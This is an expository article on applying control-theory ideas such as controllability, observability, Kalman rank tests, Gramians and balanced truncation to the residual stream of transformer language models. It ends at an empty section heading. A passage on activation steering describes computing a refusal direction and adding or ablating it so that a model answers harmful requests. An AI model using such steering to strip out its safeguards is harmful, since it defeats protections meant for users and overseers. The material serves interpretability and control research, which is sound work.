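# Controllability and observability of neural network internal states

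## Background: state-space models and the transformer's forward pass

Controllability and observability are properties of dynamical systems, whose internal state changes over time according to some rule. A system is controllable if, for any two internal states, some allowed input takes it from the first to the second. It is observable if any two different internal states give different outputs under at least one allowed input. Both ideas come from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering machines and processes. Researchers now also apply them to neural networks, where the internal state consists of activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

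Controllability concerns whether someone who can alter a running network's activations can put it into any chosen internal state, or only into some. Observability concerns whether someone who sees only the outputs can tell which state the network was in. A large language model computes thousands of activations for every word or word fragment it processes, and it is not obvious that changing a few of them gives much control over the rest, or that reading a few reveals much about the rest.

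### The linear state-space model

*State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011) defines the state of a system as the information needed, along with the input, to predict the output uniquely at any later time. The state is a set of numbers, and once it is known, no other information about the past is needed for the prediction.

A car on a straight road is a convenient example. Its position alone is not a state, because a parked car and a passing car can be at the same spot and a second later they are not. Position and velocity together are enough. Hong, Moehle and Boyd (2016), in *Linear-Quadratic Control*, write down the equations for a vehicle moving in a plane, and on a straight road these reduce to

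p(k+1) = p(k) + h v(k)

v(k+1) = (1 − hη/m) v(k) + (h/m) u(k)

Here p is position, v is velocity, k counts time steps of length h, m is the car's mass, η is a friction coefficient and u is the force from the engine or brakes. Stacking position and velocity into one vector x = (p, v) gives the standard form of a linear state-space model:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The vector x is the state, u is the input and y is the output, which is whatever an observer can measure. Boyd (2007), in *Overview*, calls A the dynamics matrix, B the input matrix and C the output or sensor matrix. Textbooks often add a term D u(k) to the second equation for inputs that affect the output immediately, but Boyd notes that D is very often zero. For the car, A has the rows (1, h) and (0, 1 − hη/m), and B is the column (0, h/m). If the only instrument is a position sensor, C is the row (1, 0).

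As an example, a car has a mass of 1,000 kg and a friction coefficient of 50 kg/s, and each time step lasts 0.1 seconds. Relative to applying no force, a force of 2,000 newtons during one step raises the velocity by 0.2 metres per second at the next step, but does not affect the position until the step after that, when it changes by two centimetres. The input therefore acts on velocity directly and on position only through A. Similarly, the sensor reading reflects position directly and velocity only through its effect on later positions.

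The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows, or equivalently its columns, that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one because the second row is twice the first, and multiplying it by any vector gives a result on the same line. Rank therefore measures how many dimensions a matrix's outputs span, which is also how many dimensions of its input it preserves. The car's B and C each have rank one, while the state has two dimensions. The ranks of larger matrices built from A, B and C determine whether a linear system is controllable and observable.

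Most systems of interest are not linear. Their general form is x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) with output y(k) = g(x(k), u(k)), where f and g may be any functions. The usual way back to matrices is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives: its entry in row i and column j says how fast the i-th component of f changes when the j-th component of x changes. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, set out the procedure. One picks a nominal trajectory, which is one particular run of the system, and considers small deviations δx and δu from it. To first order the deviations follow

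δx(k+1) ≈ A(k) δx(k) + B(k) δu(k)

where A(k) and B(k) are the Jacobians of f with respect to state and input, evaluated on the nominal run.

The matrices now carry an index because they can differ from step to step, even if f itself never changes. Suppose the friction on the car is air drag proportional to the square of its speed, with a coefficient of 0.5 kg/m. The Jacobian entry that relates the current velocity to the next is then 0.999 at 10 m/s and 0.996 at 40 m/s, so a linear model fitted at one speed is slightly wrong at the other. The approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate for large deviations, though Boyd remarks that linear methods often work "unreasonably well" on nonlinear systems.

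### The forward pass of a decoder-only transformer

Most large language models use the transformer architecture. The decoder-only version generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far and predicts the next one.

The forward pass starts with the embedding, a learned map that turns each token into a vector of d numbers. One of the models studied in *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) is Qwen3-8B-Base, a mid-sized open-weight model with a d of 4,096. The network keeps one such vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back.

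A layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first is attention, the only place where information passes between token positions. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, give the formula in matrix form, and for a single position it works as follows. Write n_i for the normalised residual vector at position i. Three learned matrices turn each such vector into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer takes the inner product of the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, divides by the square root of the query's length (its number of entries), and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function:

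w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_j′ exp(q_i · k_j′ / √d_k)

For each position i, the weights w_ij sum to one. They are positive for j ≤ i and zero for later positions, so the model can generate text from left to right. The output at position i is the weighted average Σ_j w_ij v_j, multiplied by another learned matrix that brings it back to d dimensions. Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs.

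The second sublayer is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, it rescales what it reads to a standard size. This is the normalisation step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm divides by the root mean square and does no subtraction. Both then multiply every coordinate by a learned factor. The position of this step has changed since the first transformers. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues write the block in its original form, with normalisation after each addition, so that the stream itself comes out rescaled. Dhor and Chen describe the arrangement of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, open-weight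 models from Meta and Google, in which the sublayer normalises only its own copy and the stream stays a plain sum. With that arrangement the update at position i in layer l is

a_i(l) = Attention_l(Norm(x_1(l)), …, Norm(x_i(l)))

m_i(l) = MLP_l(Norm(x_i(l) + a_i(l)))

x_i(l+1) = x_i(l) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

The MLP reads the stream after attention has added its part, so the two contributions are not independent of each other.

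After the last layer, the unembedding maps the final residual vector to one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule picks a token, for instance by sampling among the most probable ones. The model embeds that token, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

### Depth as time

The last line of the layer update has the same shape as the car's position equation: new value equals old value plus an increment. In the car, the increment is a small time step times a velocity. Dahleh and colleagues obtain the general version by taking a continuous-time linear system with matrices A and B and sampling it at intervals T, which gives

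x(k+1) = (I + TA) x(k) + TB u(k)

with I the identity matrix. Numerical analysts call this the forward Euler method. A transformer layer has a Jacobian of the same build, the identity plus the Jacobian of whatever the layer adds. If one lets the layer number l play the part of the time step k, the residual stream traces out a trajectory, and the forward pass is a run of a dynamical system.

This reading began with residual networks, an older architecture for images in which layers also add to a running vector. Several groups seem to have arrived at it at about the same time, and recent papers cite different sources. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) credits Ruthotto and Haber in 2020, *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) names Weinan E in 2017 and Chen and colleagues in 2018, and *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing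 Transformer Training Instability* (2026) cites Haber and Ruthotto in 2017.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues state conditions under which a residual network with enough layers comes arbitrarily close to the solution of the differential equation. Roughly, the weights come from a bounded function of depth, the nonlinearity is smooth, the starting points lie in a bounded region, and each layer's contribution shrinks as the number of layers grows. A trained transformer, however, has a fixed number of layers, and nothing forces neighbouring layers to have similar weights. The state-space view still applies, because it does not depend on the continuous limit. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines the forward pass directly as a discrete-time system on the vectors of the whole token sequence, with a separate map for each layer.

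Unlike the car, which obeys the same equation at every step, a transformer has new weights in every layer. Even its linearised version is therefore a linear time-varying system, meaning that its matrices may differ from step to step. The run is also short, since it ends after the last layer. The state is very large. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with d = 4,096, it contains about 4.1 million numbers at each layer. One position's vector is much smaller, but attention also draws on the other positions, so the vector qualifies as a state only if we hold those positions fixed or treat their contributions as inputs.

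In an ordinary forward pass nothing corresponds to the driver's foot on the pedal. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, write a trained feedforward network as

h(l+1) = f_l(h(l)), with logits z = g(h(L))

where h(0) is the data fed to the network and L is the last layer. The data set the starting state and no further input arrives. Similarly, the car's sensor gives a reading at every step, while the logits appear only at the end. (Rodríguez Abella and colleagues do have an input at every layer, namely the weights, which training has to choose. That is a useful way to study training, but in a trained network the weights are fixed.) To get terms that look like B u(k) and C x(k) at each layer, somebody has to add them from outside. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside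 trained networks, do this routinely.

### Reading and writing activations

A probe is a small model that reads a quantity from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many labelled texts, such as polite and abusive ones, records the residual vectors at some layer and fits a classifier to them. The simplest classifier is linear. It computes an inner product w · x(l), adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. If we ignore the constant and the threshold, w is one row of a sensor matrix C, just as (1, 0) is for the car.

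Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measure the strength of a feature from activations without training a classifier. They average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one to get a direction v. They use the inner product of v with an activation as the feature's strength. They note that other features also affect this value, because the directions for different features are only roughly at right angles.

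A successful probe shows that a simple function can extract a quantity from the activations. It does not show that the quantity affects the model's output. The probe reads the state directly, which a person who sees only the logits or the generated text cannot do.

Activation steering is the corresponding operation for writing. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations at run time, without changing the weights. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu et al., 2025) describes the common method, using refusal as the example. The steering vector r is the difference between the average activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones. Steering replaces x(l) with x(l) + α r, where the number α sets the strength. The example aims to make the model answer harmful requests, but the same method can make it refuse them or change other traits, such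 as truthfulness or toxicity. A variant called directional ablation subtracts from x(l) its component along r, so that none of the feature remains in that direction. This variant both reads and writes, because it must measure the component before removing it.

In state-space terms, Skifstad and colleagues write steering as

x(l+1) = F_l(x(l)) + u(l)

where F_l is the unmodified layer, x(l) is the residual vector at the last token position and u(l) is the added vector. The missing pedal is now there. If u(l) may be any vector of d numbers, the input matrix B is the identity, with rank d. If the researcher has one steering vector r and can vary only its strength, B is the single column r and has rank one. Suppose the reading along a unit direction v is 2 and the target is 5. The smallest change that achieves this is to add 3v. That fixes one number out of d at that layer, and what the later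 layers make of the change is a further question.

Controllability and observability would not be hard to establish with complete access to the model. Someone who could add any vector at every position could overwrite the state, and someone who could record every activation would not need to infer the state from outputs. Real interventions and measurements are narrower, so knowing that a direction is "in the model" is not enough. Hamadouche and Hussain describe two cases where it falls short: the data may excite a direction strongly while the logits barely respond to it, or the logits may be sensitive to a direction that the data rarely reach. In *When control meets large language models*, a survey of work joining control theory and language models, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) note that steering still lacks a formal theory of reachability, which would describe the states an allowed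 intervention can produce. How well steering works depends on the local geometry of the activations, and too strong a push can make the text incoherent.

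## Controllability and observability in linear systems

For a linear system, control theory describes exactly which states an input can produce and which states cannot be distinguished from the outputs. *Controllability and observability*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, lists a 1960 paper by Rudolf Kalman as the founding work, and the standard tests are named after him. These tests apply to the linear state-space model with matrices A, B and C, here with n state coordinates, m inputs and p outputs.

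### Reaching a state

The literature uses the word "controllable" in more than one way. NPTEL's *Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems*, a set of course notes, lists three meanings: an input can take any state to any other state, an input can take any state to zero, or an input can take the zero state anywhere. The usual name for getting from zero to anywhere is reachability. To see how the three relate, apply the state equation k times:

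x(k) = A^k x(0) + A^(k−1)B u(0) + … + AB u(k−2) + B u(k−1)

The term A^k x(0) is where the system would drift with no input. Everything else is a weighted sum of the columns of the matrix

R_k = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(k−1)B]

and the inputs are the weights. Starting from zero, the reachable set after k steps is therefore exactly the set of all weighted sums of these columns. It is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin.

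Getting from a state s to a state d requires inputs whose combined effect is d − A^k s. If the columns of R_k span the state space, such inputs exist for every s and d, so being able to reach every state from zero is equivalent to being able to go from any state to any other.

Control to zero is a weaker property when A is singular, meaning that it sends some nonzero vector to zero. The inputs then have to cancel only vectors of the form A^k s, which no longer fill the state space. *Reachability of DT LTI Systems*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the exact condition, which is that every vector of the form A^n s must lie in the column space of R_n. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* has an extreme example, the system x(k+1) = 0, in which every state goes to zero in one step although the input has no effect. In a less trivial example from Purdue lecture notes, A²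 is zero, so every state goes to zero within two steps without any input, but the input can produce only states on a single line. A network layer can also discard information, so proving that some input brings its activations to zero would establish little about which activations an input can produce.

A system is output controllable if the inputs can bring the output y to any chosen value, which is possible when the matrix C R_n has rank p. If the output includes a direct term D u(k), the columns of D are appended to C R_n before the rank is computed. State controllability and output controllability do not imply each other. A car with two identical position sensors is state controllable but not output controllable, because its two readings can never differ. A system with a thousand state coordinates and one sensor can be output controllable even if the input moves the state along only one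 direction, as long as movement in that direction changes the sensor's reading. Success in steering a language model's logits is therefore evidence of output controllability, but it does not establish whether the residual stream is controllable.

None of these properties guarantees that an input can hold the system in a state it has reached. The textbook chapter notes that an input can hold the state at x only if x = Ax + Bu for some u, and many reachable states don't satisfy this condition. For example, the car can pass through a given point at 30 m/s but cannot stay there at that velocity.

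### Kalman's rank tests

Kalman's test for controllability is that

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B] = n

The controllability matrix stops at A^(n−1)B because later steps add no new directions. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, its characteristic polynomial is (λ − 0.9)(λ − 0.5) = λ² − 1.4λ + 0.45, so A² = 1.4A − 0.45I. Then A²B = 1.4AB − 0.45B, which lies in the space that B and AB already span. In n dimensions, A^n and every higher power are weighted sums of I, A, …, A^(n−1), so taking more than n steps does not make any new targets reachable.

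For the 1,000 kg car from the earlier example, B is (0, 0.0001) and AB is (0.00001, 0.0000995). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two and the car is controllable.

Observability concerns the opposite direction, from outputs back to the state. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Observability*, call a state unobservable if it produces the same outputs as the zero state for every input. A linear system is observable if zero is its only unobservable state. This agrees with the definition in terms of pairs of states, because two states of a linear system are indistinguishable exactly when their difference is unobservable.

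The inputs turn out not to matter. An observer who knows them can compute their contribution to the outputs and subtract it. What remains after k steps is

y(0) = C x(0), y(1) = CA x(0), …, y(k−1) = CA^(k−1) x(0)

These linear equations for x(0) have a unique solution if and only if the matrix O_k, formed by stacking C, CA, …, CA^(k−1) vertically, has rank n. The Cayley–Hamilton theorem again limits the number of useful steps to n, so the system is observable if and only if O_n has rank n.

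With a position sensor on the car, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 0.1). The rank is two, and the observer recovers the velocity by subtracting two successive positions and dividing by 0.1 seconds. With a speedometer instead, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0, 0.995). The rank is one, and the observer cannot determine the car's starting position from any number of speedometer readings.

Observability can also depend on the sampling interval. Dahleh and colleagues consider an oscillating particle whose position is measured at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, every sample equals the starting position or its negative, so the samples contain no information about the velocity. The system is observable at any other interval.

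### Eigenvectors and duality

The Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test gives the same verdict as Kalman's and also identifies what is out of reach. A left eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector w with wᵀA = λwᵀ for some number λ. The system is uncontrollable if and only if some left eigenvector also satisfies wᵀB = 0. One direction of the proof takes a line. If both equations hold, then

wᵀx(k+1) = λ wᵀx(k) + wᵀB u(k) = λ wᵀx(k)

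and the quantity wᵀx evolves on its own, whatever the input does. An equivalent form is that the matrix [λI − A, B] must have rank n for every λ, real or complex. Only the eigenvalues of A need checking, since λI − A has full rank everywhere else. For observability the condition concerns the ordinary (right) eigenvectors v of A, and the system is unobservable if and only if Cv = 0 for one of them.

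Dahleh and colleagues apply the test to a system in which A is three times the 2 × 2 identity matrix and B is (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are left eigenvectors of A, and neither is orthogonal to B. But they share the eigenvalue 3, so any nonzero combination of them is also a left eigenvector, including w = (1, −1), for which wᵀB = 0. The single input affects both coordinates equally, so it cannot change how the difference between them evolves.

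The same happens whenever A is a multiple of the identity. A single input column can then move the state only along one line, no matter how many steps are taken. This matters for activation steering because the Jacobian of a transformer layer is the identity plus the Jacobian of what the layer adds. To first order, adding the same steering vector at many layers can move the state off that vector's line only because of the second term.

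Transposing O_n gives [Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ, …, (Aᵀ)^(n−1)Cᵀ], which is the reachability matrix of a system with Aᵀ in place of A and Cᵀ in place of B. A system is therefore observable exactly when this other system, called its dual, is controllable, and every theorem about one property yields a theorem about the other. For example, the dual of control to zero is constructibility, the ability to work out the present state from past inputs and outputs. When A is singular, a system can be constructible without being observable. If A maps a coordinate to zero, for instance, an observer can know that its present value is zero without knowing its initial value.

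### Kalman's four parts

A system that fails one of the tests may still be controllable and observable in part. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that a suitable change of coordinates splits the state of any linear system into four parts: x_a, which inputs can drive but outputs do not show; x_b, which inputs can drive and outputs show; x_c, for which neither holds; and x_d, which outputs show but inputs cannot drive. The coordinates are not unique, but the sizes of the parts are. In the notation of Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, adapted to Kalman's letters, the equations for constant matrices become

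x_a(k+1) = A_aa x_a(k) + A_ab x_b(k) + A_ac x_c(k) + A_ad x_d(k) + B_a u(k)

x_b(k+1) = A_bb x_b(k) + A_bd x_d(k) + B_b u(k)

x_c(k+1) = A_cc x_c(k) + A_cd x_d(k)

x_d(k+1) = A_dd x_d(k)

y(k) = C_b x_b(k) + C_d x_d(k)

If the system starts at zero, x_d stays at zero and the output depends on x_b alone. This leads to Kalman's main result that experiments that feed inputs to a system at rest and record the outputs identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. They identify that part only up to a change of coordinates.

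Kalman's illustration is an electrical circuit with an inductor and a capacitor, matched so that the circuit's resistance is constant. In suitable coordinates, the voltage source drives one of the circuit's two state variables, which has no effect on the current, while the other affects the current but does not respond to the source. If the circuit starts at rest, the current follows the voltage as it would in a resistor, so measurements at the terminals cannot reveal that the circuit has a state.

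The hidden part of the state can be unstable. In Lall's example, A is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 2), B is (1, 1) and C is (1, 0). The system is controllable, and the input excites both coordinates. The second coordinate then grows exponentially, but its growth does not appear in the output.

### Gramians and the energy of control

A rank test has a yes-or-no answer. Gramians give a graded one. The k-step controllability and observability Gramians are the n × n matrices

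W_k = R_k R_kᵀ = Σ A^i B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^i

Q_k = O_kᵀ O_k = Σ (Aᵀ)^i Cᵀ C A^i

with both sums running from i = 0 to k − 1. W_k has rank n exactly when R_k does, and Q_k exactly when O_k does, so the Gramians contain the rank tests.

They also measure effort. Usually many input sequences lead from zero to the same target x, and one of them has the smallest energy, meaning the smallest sum of squared inputs. Lecture notes from Stanford derive it as the least-norm solution of a set of linear equations. Its energy is

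E = xᵀ W_k⁻¹ x

which the notes offer as a practical measure of controllability. From a starting state s other than zero, the formula applies with x − A^k s in place of x. On the output side, a state x with no further input produces outputs whose squares add up to xᵀ Q_k x.

Suppose A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and B = (1, 0.01). Each coordinate decays at its own rate, and the input acts on x_1 a hundred times as strongly as on x_2. The columns of the reachability matrix, (1, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.005), are not multiples of each other, so the rank is two and the system is controllable. The Hautus test gives the same result, since the left eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the nonzero products 1 and 0.01 with B.

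Reaching (1, 0) in two steps takes inputs of 2.5 and then −1.25, with a total energy of 7.8. Reaching (0, 1) takes inputs of −250 and then 225, with a total energy of 113,125. These large inputs nearly cancel each other. Each moves x_1 a long way, and x_2 can end at 1 while x_1 returns to zero only because the two states decay at different rates.

| Target | Least energy in two steps | Least energy as the number of steps grows without limit |
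|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 113,125 | 14,180 |
| x_2 = 1, any x_1 | 8,000 | 7,500 |

More time reduces the input energy needed, but even with unlimited time, reaching (0, 1) takes about 39,000 times as much energy as reaching (1, 0). Leaving x_1 uncontrolled cuts the energy for the two-step task by a factor of fourteen. The lowest-energy inputs, 40 and then 80, bring x_2 to 1 but leave x_1 at 116. Steering a single feature while ignoring the rest of the state may have similar side effects.

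With at most one unit of energy and two steps, the reachable states form an ellipse about 2.7 long and 0.006 wide. The rank test checks only whether the width is nonzero. Passing it is weak evidence of practical control, since an arbitrarily small entry in B is enough to pass.

By duality, the same example applies to observation. Keep the same A and let the sensor be C = (1, 0.01). The system is observable, and with perfect readings, x_2(0) = 225 y(0) − 250 y(1) exactly. If each reading has an independent random error of 0.01, the error in x_2(0) is typically about 3.4, whereas the error in x_1(0) is about 0.03. Kao and Hennequin (2019), in *Neuroscience out of control*, a review of control theory for brain circuits, interpret the observability Gramian as a measure of how confidently an ideal observer can estimate the state along a given direction.

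All these energies depend on the units of the state. If x_2 is measured in hundredths, its input entry is 1 instead of 0.01, and reaching the new (0, 1) takes an energy of 11.3. The physical system is the same, but the target is a hundred times closer. Comparing energies between directions makes sense only if the coordinates share a meaningful scale.

Gramians also exist for linear time-varying systems, where products of different matrices replace the powers of A. Write Φ(k, i) = A(k−1) ⋯ A(i+1)A(i) for the map from step i to step k, with Φ(i, i) = I. The state response, as in McGill's *Linear Discrete-Time Systems; Reachability and Controllability*, is

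x(k) = Φ(k, 0) x(0) + Σ Φ(k, i+1) B(i) u(i)

and the Gramians over k steps are

W(0, k) = Σ Φ(k, i+1) B(i) B(i)ᵀ Φ(k, i+1)ᵀ

M(0, k) = Σ Φ(i, 0)ᵀ C(i)ᵀ C(i) Φ(i, 0)

where i again runs from 0 to k − 1. The energy formula holds with W(0, k) in place of W_k. But the reachable set no longer has to grow with the number of steps. If one of the matrices A(k) sends every state to zero, it wipes out whatever the earlier inputs achieved, and a system that was controllable over five steps may not be controllable over six.

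### Hankel singular values and balanced truncation

A direction matters to a system's input–output behaviour only if inputs drive it and outputs show it. Either Gramian alone can mislead, and, as Stanford's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) notes, both change with the coordinates. Their product behaves better. Suppose the system is stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below one. The sums for W_k and Q_k then converge to limits P and Q as k grows, and the Hankel singular values are

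σ_i = √λ_i(PQ)

where λ_i(PQ) are the eigenvalues of PQ in decreasing order. A change of coordinates x = Tz turns PQ into T⁻¹PQT, which has the same eigenvalues, so the σ_i belong to the system and not to its description.

If the inputs have a total energy of one up to time zero and are zero afterward, the greatest possible energy of the outputs from then on is σ_1², the square of the largest Hankel singular value. Dahleh and colleagues set this result as an exercise.

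With A = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (1, 0.01) and a sensor C = (1, 1), the Hankel singular values are about 5.27 and 0.007. The direction that is hard to drive also has little effect on the output. Changing the sensor to C = (1, 100) raises the values to 5.98 and 0.62. The input still drives x_2 just as weakly, but the sensor's larger weight on x_2 compensates, so someone looking only at the controllability Gramian would wrongly dismiss that coordinate.

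For any stable system that is controllable and observable, there are coordinates in which P and Q are equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Balanced Realization*, construct them explicitly. In these balanced coordinates, the directions that are easy to drive are also the ones that are easy to read. Balanced truncation keeps the r coordinates with the largest values and deletes the rest, along with the corresponding rows and columns of A, B and C. If σ_r is strictly larger than σ_(r+1), the smaller system is stable, and its error has bounds on both sides:

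σ_(r+1) ≤ ‖G − G_r‖ ≤ 2(σ_(r+1) + … + σ_n)

Here G is the full system, G_r is the reduced one, and the norm is the largest factor by which their difference can magnify an input signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy. *Balanced Realization* (Frazzoli, 2011) states both bounds. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) gives the upper bound in discrete time and uses it to shrink neural networks that contain linear systems.

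In the example with C = (1, 1), the full system amplifies a steady input by a factor of 10.02, and reducing it to one coordinate causes an error of at most 0.014. With C = (1, 100), the factor is 12, and every one-coordinate system has an error of at least 0.62.

### Premises of the linear theorems

These results all assume superposition, meaning that the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses, and the effect of the starting state adds to that of the inputs. Because of superposition, the reachable set is a flat space, a system that can reach every state from zero can reach every state from anywhere, and an observer can subtract the effect of known inputs. Tests for nonlinear systems have to allow for reachable sets that may be curved and may depend on the starting state, and for pairs of states that may produce the same output under one input and different outputs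 under another.

The theorems also assume that inputs can be any real numbers, however large. In the example, if inputs must stay between -1 and 1, x_2 can never exceed 0.02 when the system starts at zero. The state (0, 1) is then unreachable, although the rank is still two. Moving the car one metre and stopping it within two steps of 0.1 seconds requires a force of 100,000 newtons followed by 99,500 in reverse, which accelerates the car at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity.

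One-sided input limits restrict the reachable states more. In another exercise by Dahleh and colleagues, a single input must stay between 0 and 1, and A has a nonnegative real eigenvalue. The reachable states then all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, because multiplying the state equation by the matching left eigenvector w gives a sum whose terms all have the same sign. If the inputs come from a finite list of N options, the system can reach at most N^k states in a continuous state space after k steps from a given start.

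The theory also assumes a fixed, finite number of state coordinates. The rank tests compare a rank with n, and the Cayley–Hamilton theorem needs a square matrix of fixed size. Kalman notes that this assumption excludes even a simple device that outputs the rate of change of its input, because its state is a whole function and usually has infinitely many dimensions. A system that gains coordinates as it runs needs a new n at every step, and its maps from one step to the next are not square.

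Kalman's matrices also require A, B and C to be constant. They contain powers of A, which represent repeated application of the same map, but a transformer's layers differ. For a time-varying system, W(0, k) and M(0, k) replace the rank tests, and n steps are no longer guaranteed to suffice. The four-part decomposition still exists at each moment, but Kalman found that the sizes of the parts can change over time unless the matrices vary periodically or analytically (as convergent power series in time). The infinite sums P and Q, which define the Hankel singular values, have no direct counterpart in a run that ends after a few dozen layers. The finite-horizon Gramians still apply to such a run, and their values depend on which layers the horizon includes.

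## What counts as the state, the input and the output

A trained transformer has no built-in division into state, input and output. Controllability and observability are defined for it only after someone has chosen what counts as time, which numbers make up the state, what the controller may change and what the observer may see. The same model can be controllable under one set of choices and uncontrollable under another.

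Researchers have not settled on a convention. Within a single survey, Nosrati and colleagues treat the token sequence as the state when they discuss prompting and the hidden activations as the state when they discuss the model's internals. Both choices are legitimate, but a theorem proved for one may not hold for the other.

### Time and state

Token position, like depth, can serve as the time variable. Each step then runs the whole network and adds one token, and the steps continue for as long as the text grows. Some architectures need both depth and position. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe recurrent networks, an older design that carries a memory from one token to the next, using a memory c(k, i) with one index for the layer and one for the position.

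Whether a language model has a state depends on what counts as time. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) calls a language model a "stateless feed-forward map" because, apart from random sampling, its response to a given text is always the same. The model has memory only when sampled tokens go back into its input, and that memory is the text itself. The paper calls this sliding window of tokens the "neural state", although it contains no activations. If time is depth instead, a single forward pass has a state at every layer.

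Under either choice, the state and the future inputs together must determine the system's future behaviour. With depth as time, the residual vectors of all positions at one layer meet this requirement. For a given prompt, the vector at the last position also meets it. Causal attention prevents a position from drawing on later ones, so adding something at the last position doesn't change the earlier vectors, and we can treat them as a fixed part of each layer's map. The next-token logits also come from the last position. Skifstad and colleagues intervene only there, which keeps the state at d numbers for a prompt of any length. Dhor and Chen also follow a single position but count attention's contribution to it as an input.

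If token position is treated as time, the state could be the token context, which is the text that the model takes into account. It could also be the key–value cache. During generation, software usually stores the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier positions, so that the network doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache and the next token determine everything that follows.

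The choice of input limits what can serve as the state. If only tokens enter the model, the cache is a function of the text, and either one can be the state. But suppose a researcher also edits activations, adding a steering vector only while the model processes the first ten tokens. The keys and values cached at those positions still carry the vector's effect, and later positions attend to them. A second run on the same text without steering can continue differently, so the cache can still serve as the state but the text no longer can.

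The candidates for the state also differ greatly in size. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and a width d of 2,304. For each token, every layer stores four keys and four values of 256 numbers each. After 1,000 tokens, the residual vector at one position has 2,304 coordinates, the vectors at all positions together have 2.3 million, and the key-value cache has 53 million.

### Inputs and outputs

A chatbot's user can choose only tokens, from a finite list. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) also allows inputs from a continuous space of embedding vectors, as in prompt tuning, which uses optimisation to find vectors that replace prompt tokens. A researcher who runs the model can steer it by adding vectors to its activations. A developer can also edit its weights, and Nosrati and colleagues note that such an edit is permanent, whereas prompts and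 steering have temporary effects. *Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks via Nonlinear Control Theory* (Tabuada and Gharesifard, 2020) treats all the weights as inputs, with a new set of values at every layer.

When the controller can act also matters. Soatto and colleagues first consider a user who picks only the first token, then one who writes the opening text, and finally one who takes turns with the model.

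The output available to an observer may be the logits, the chosen tokens or the reading of a probe. With a two-word vocabulary, logits of (2.0, 1.9) and (5.0, 1.0) produce the same word under greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the largest logit. An observer of the logits can tell the two cases apart immediately, but an observer of the text can do so only if later tokens differ.

Random sampling complicates the definition of controllability, because the same input may produce the target on one run and not on the next. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), a paper on prompting as a control problem, avoids this by assuming greedy decoding. Soatto and colleagues keep the randomness and require that the model reach the target with probability close to one.

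The table sets out the main combinations.

| Set-up | Time | State | Input | Output | What controllability would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at the last position (Skifstad and colleagues) | Layer | Residual vector at the last position | Vector added at each layer | Reading along a feature direction | Added vectors can produce any residual vector |
| One position among many (Dhor and Chen) | Layer | Residual vector at one position | Attention writes | Chosen functions of that vector | Attention writes could produce any residual vector |
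| Whole forward pass | Layer | Residual vectors at all positions | Vectors added at some positions | Logits | Added vectors can produce any combination of residual vectors |
| Generation with a cache | Token | Key–value cache | Tokens, embeddings or added vectors | Logits or sampled tokens | Inputs can turn any cache into any other |
| Token window (Liu and colleagues) | Token | Last c tokens | Next token or embedding | Activations | Inputs can fill the window with any text |
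| Prompting (*What's the Magic Word?*) | Token | Whole text so far | Prompt tokens | Last few tokens | Some prompt makes the model produce any chosen text |
| Training (Tabuada and Gharesifard) | Layer | One activation vector for each training example | Weights | Final activation vectors | One set of weights takes every example to its target |

### Adding any vector at a layer

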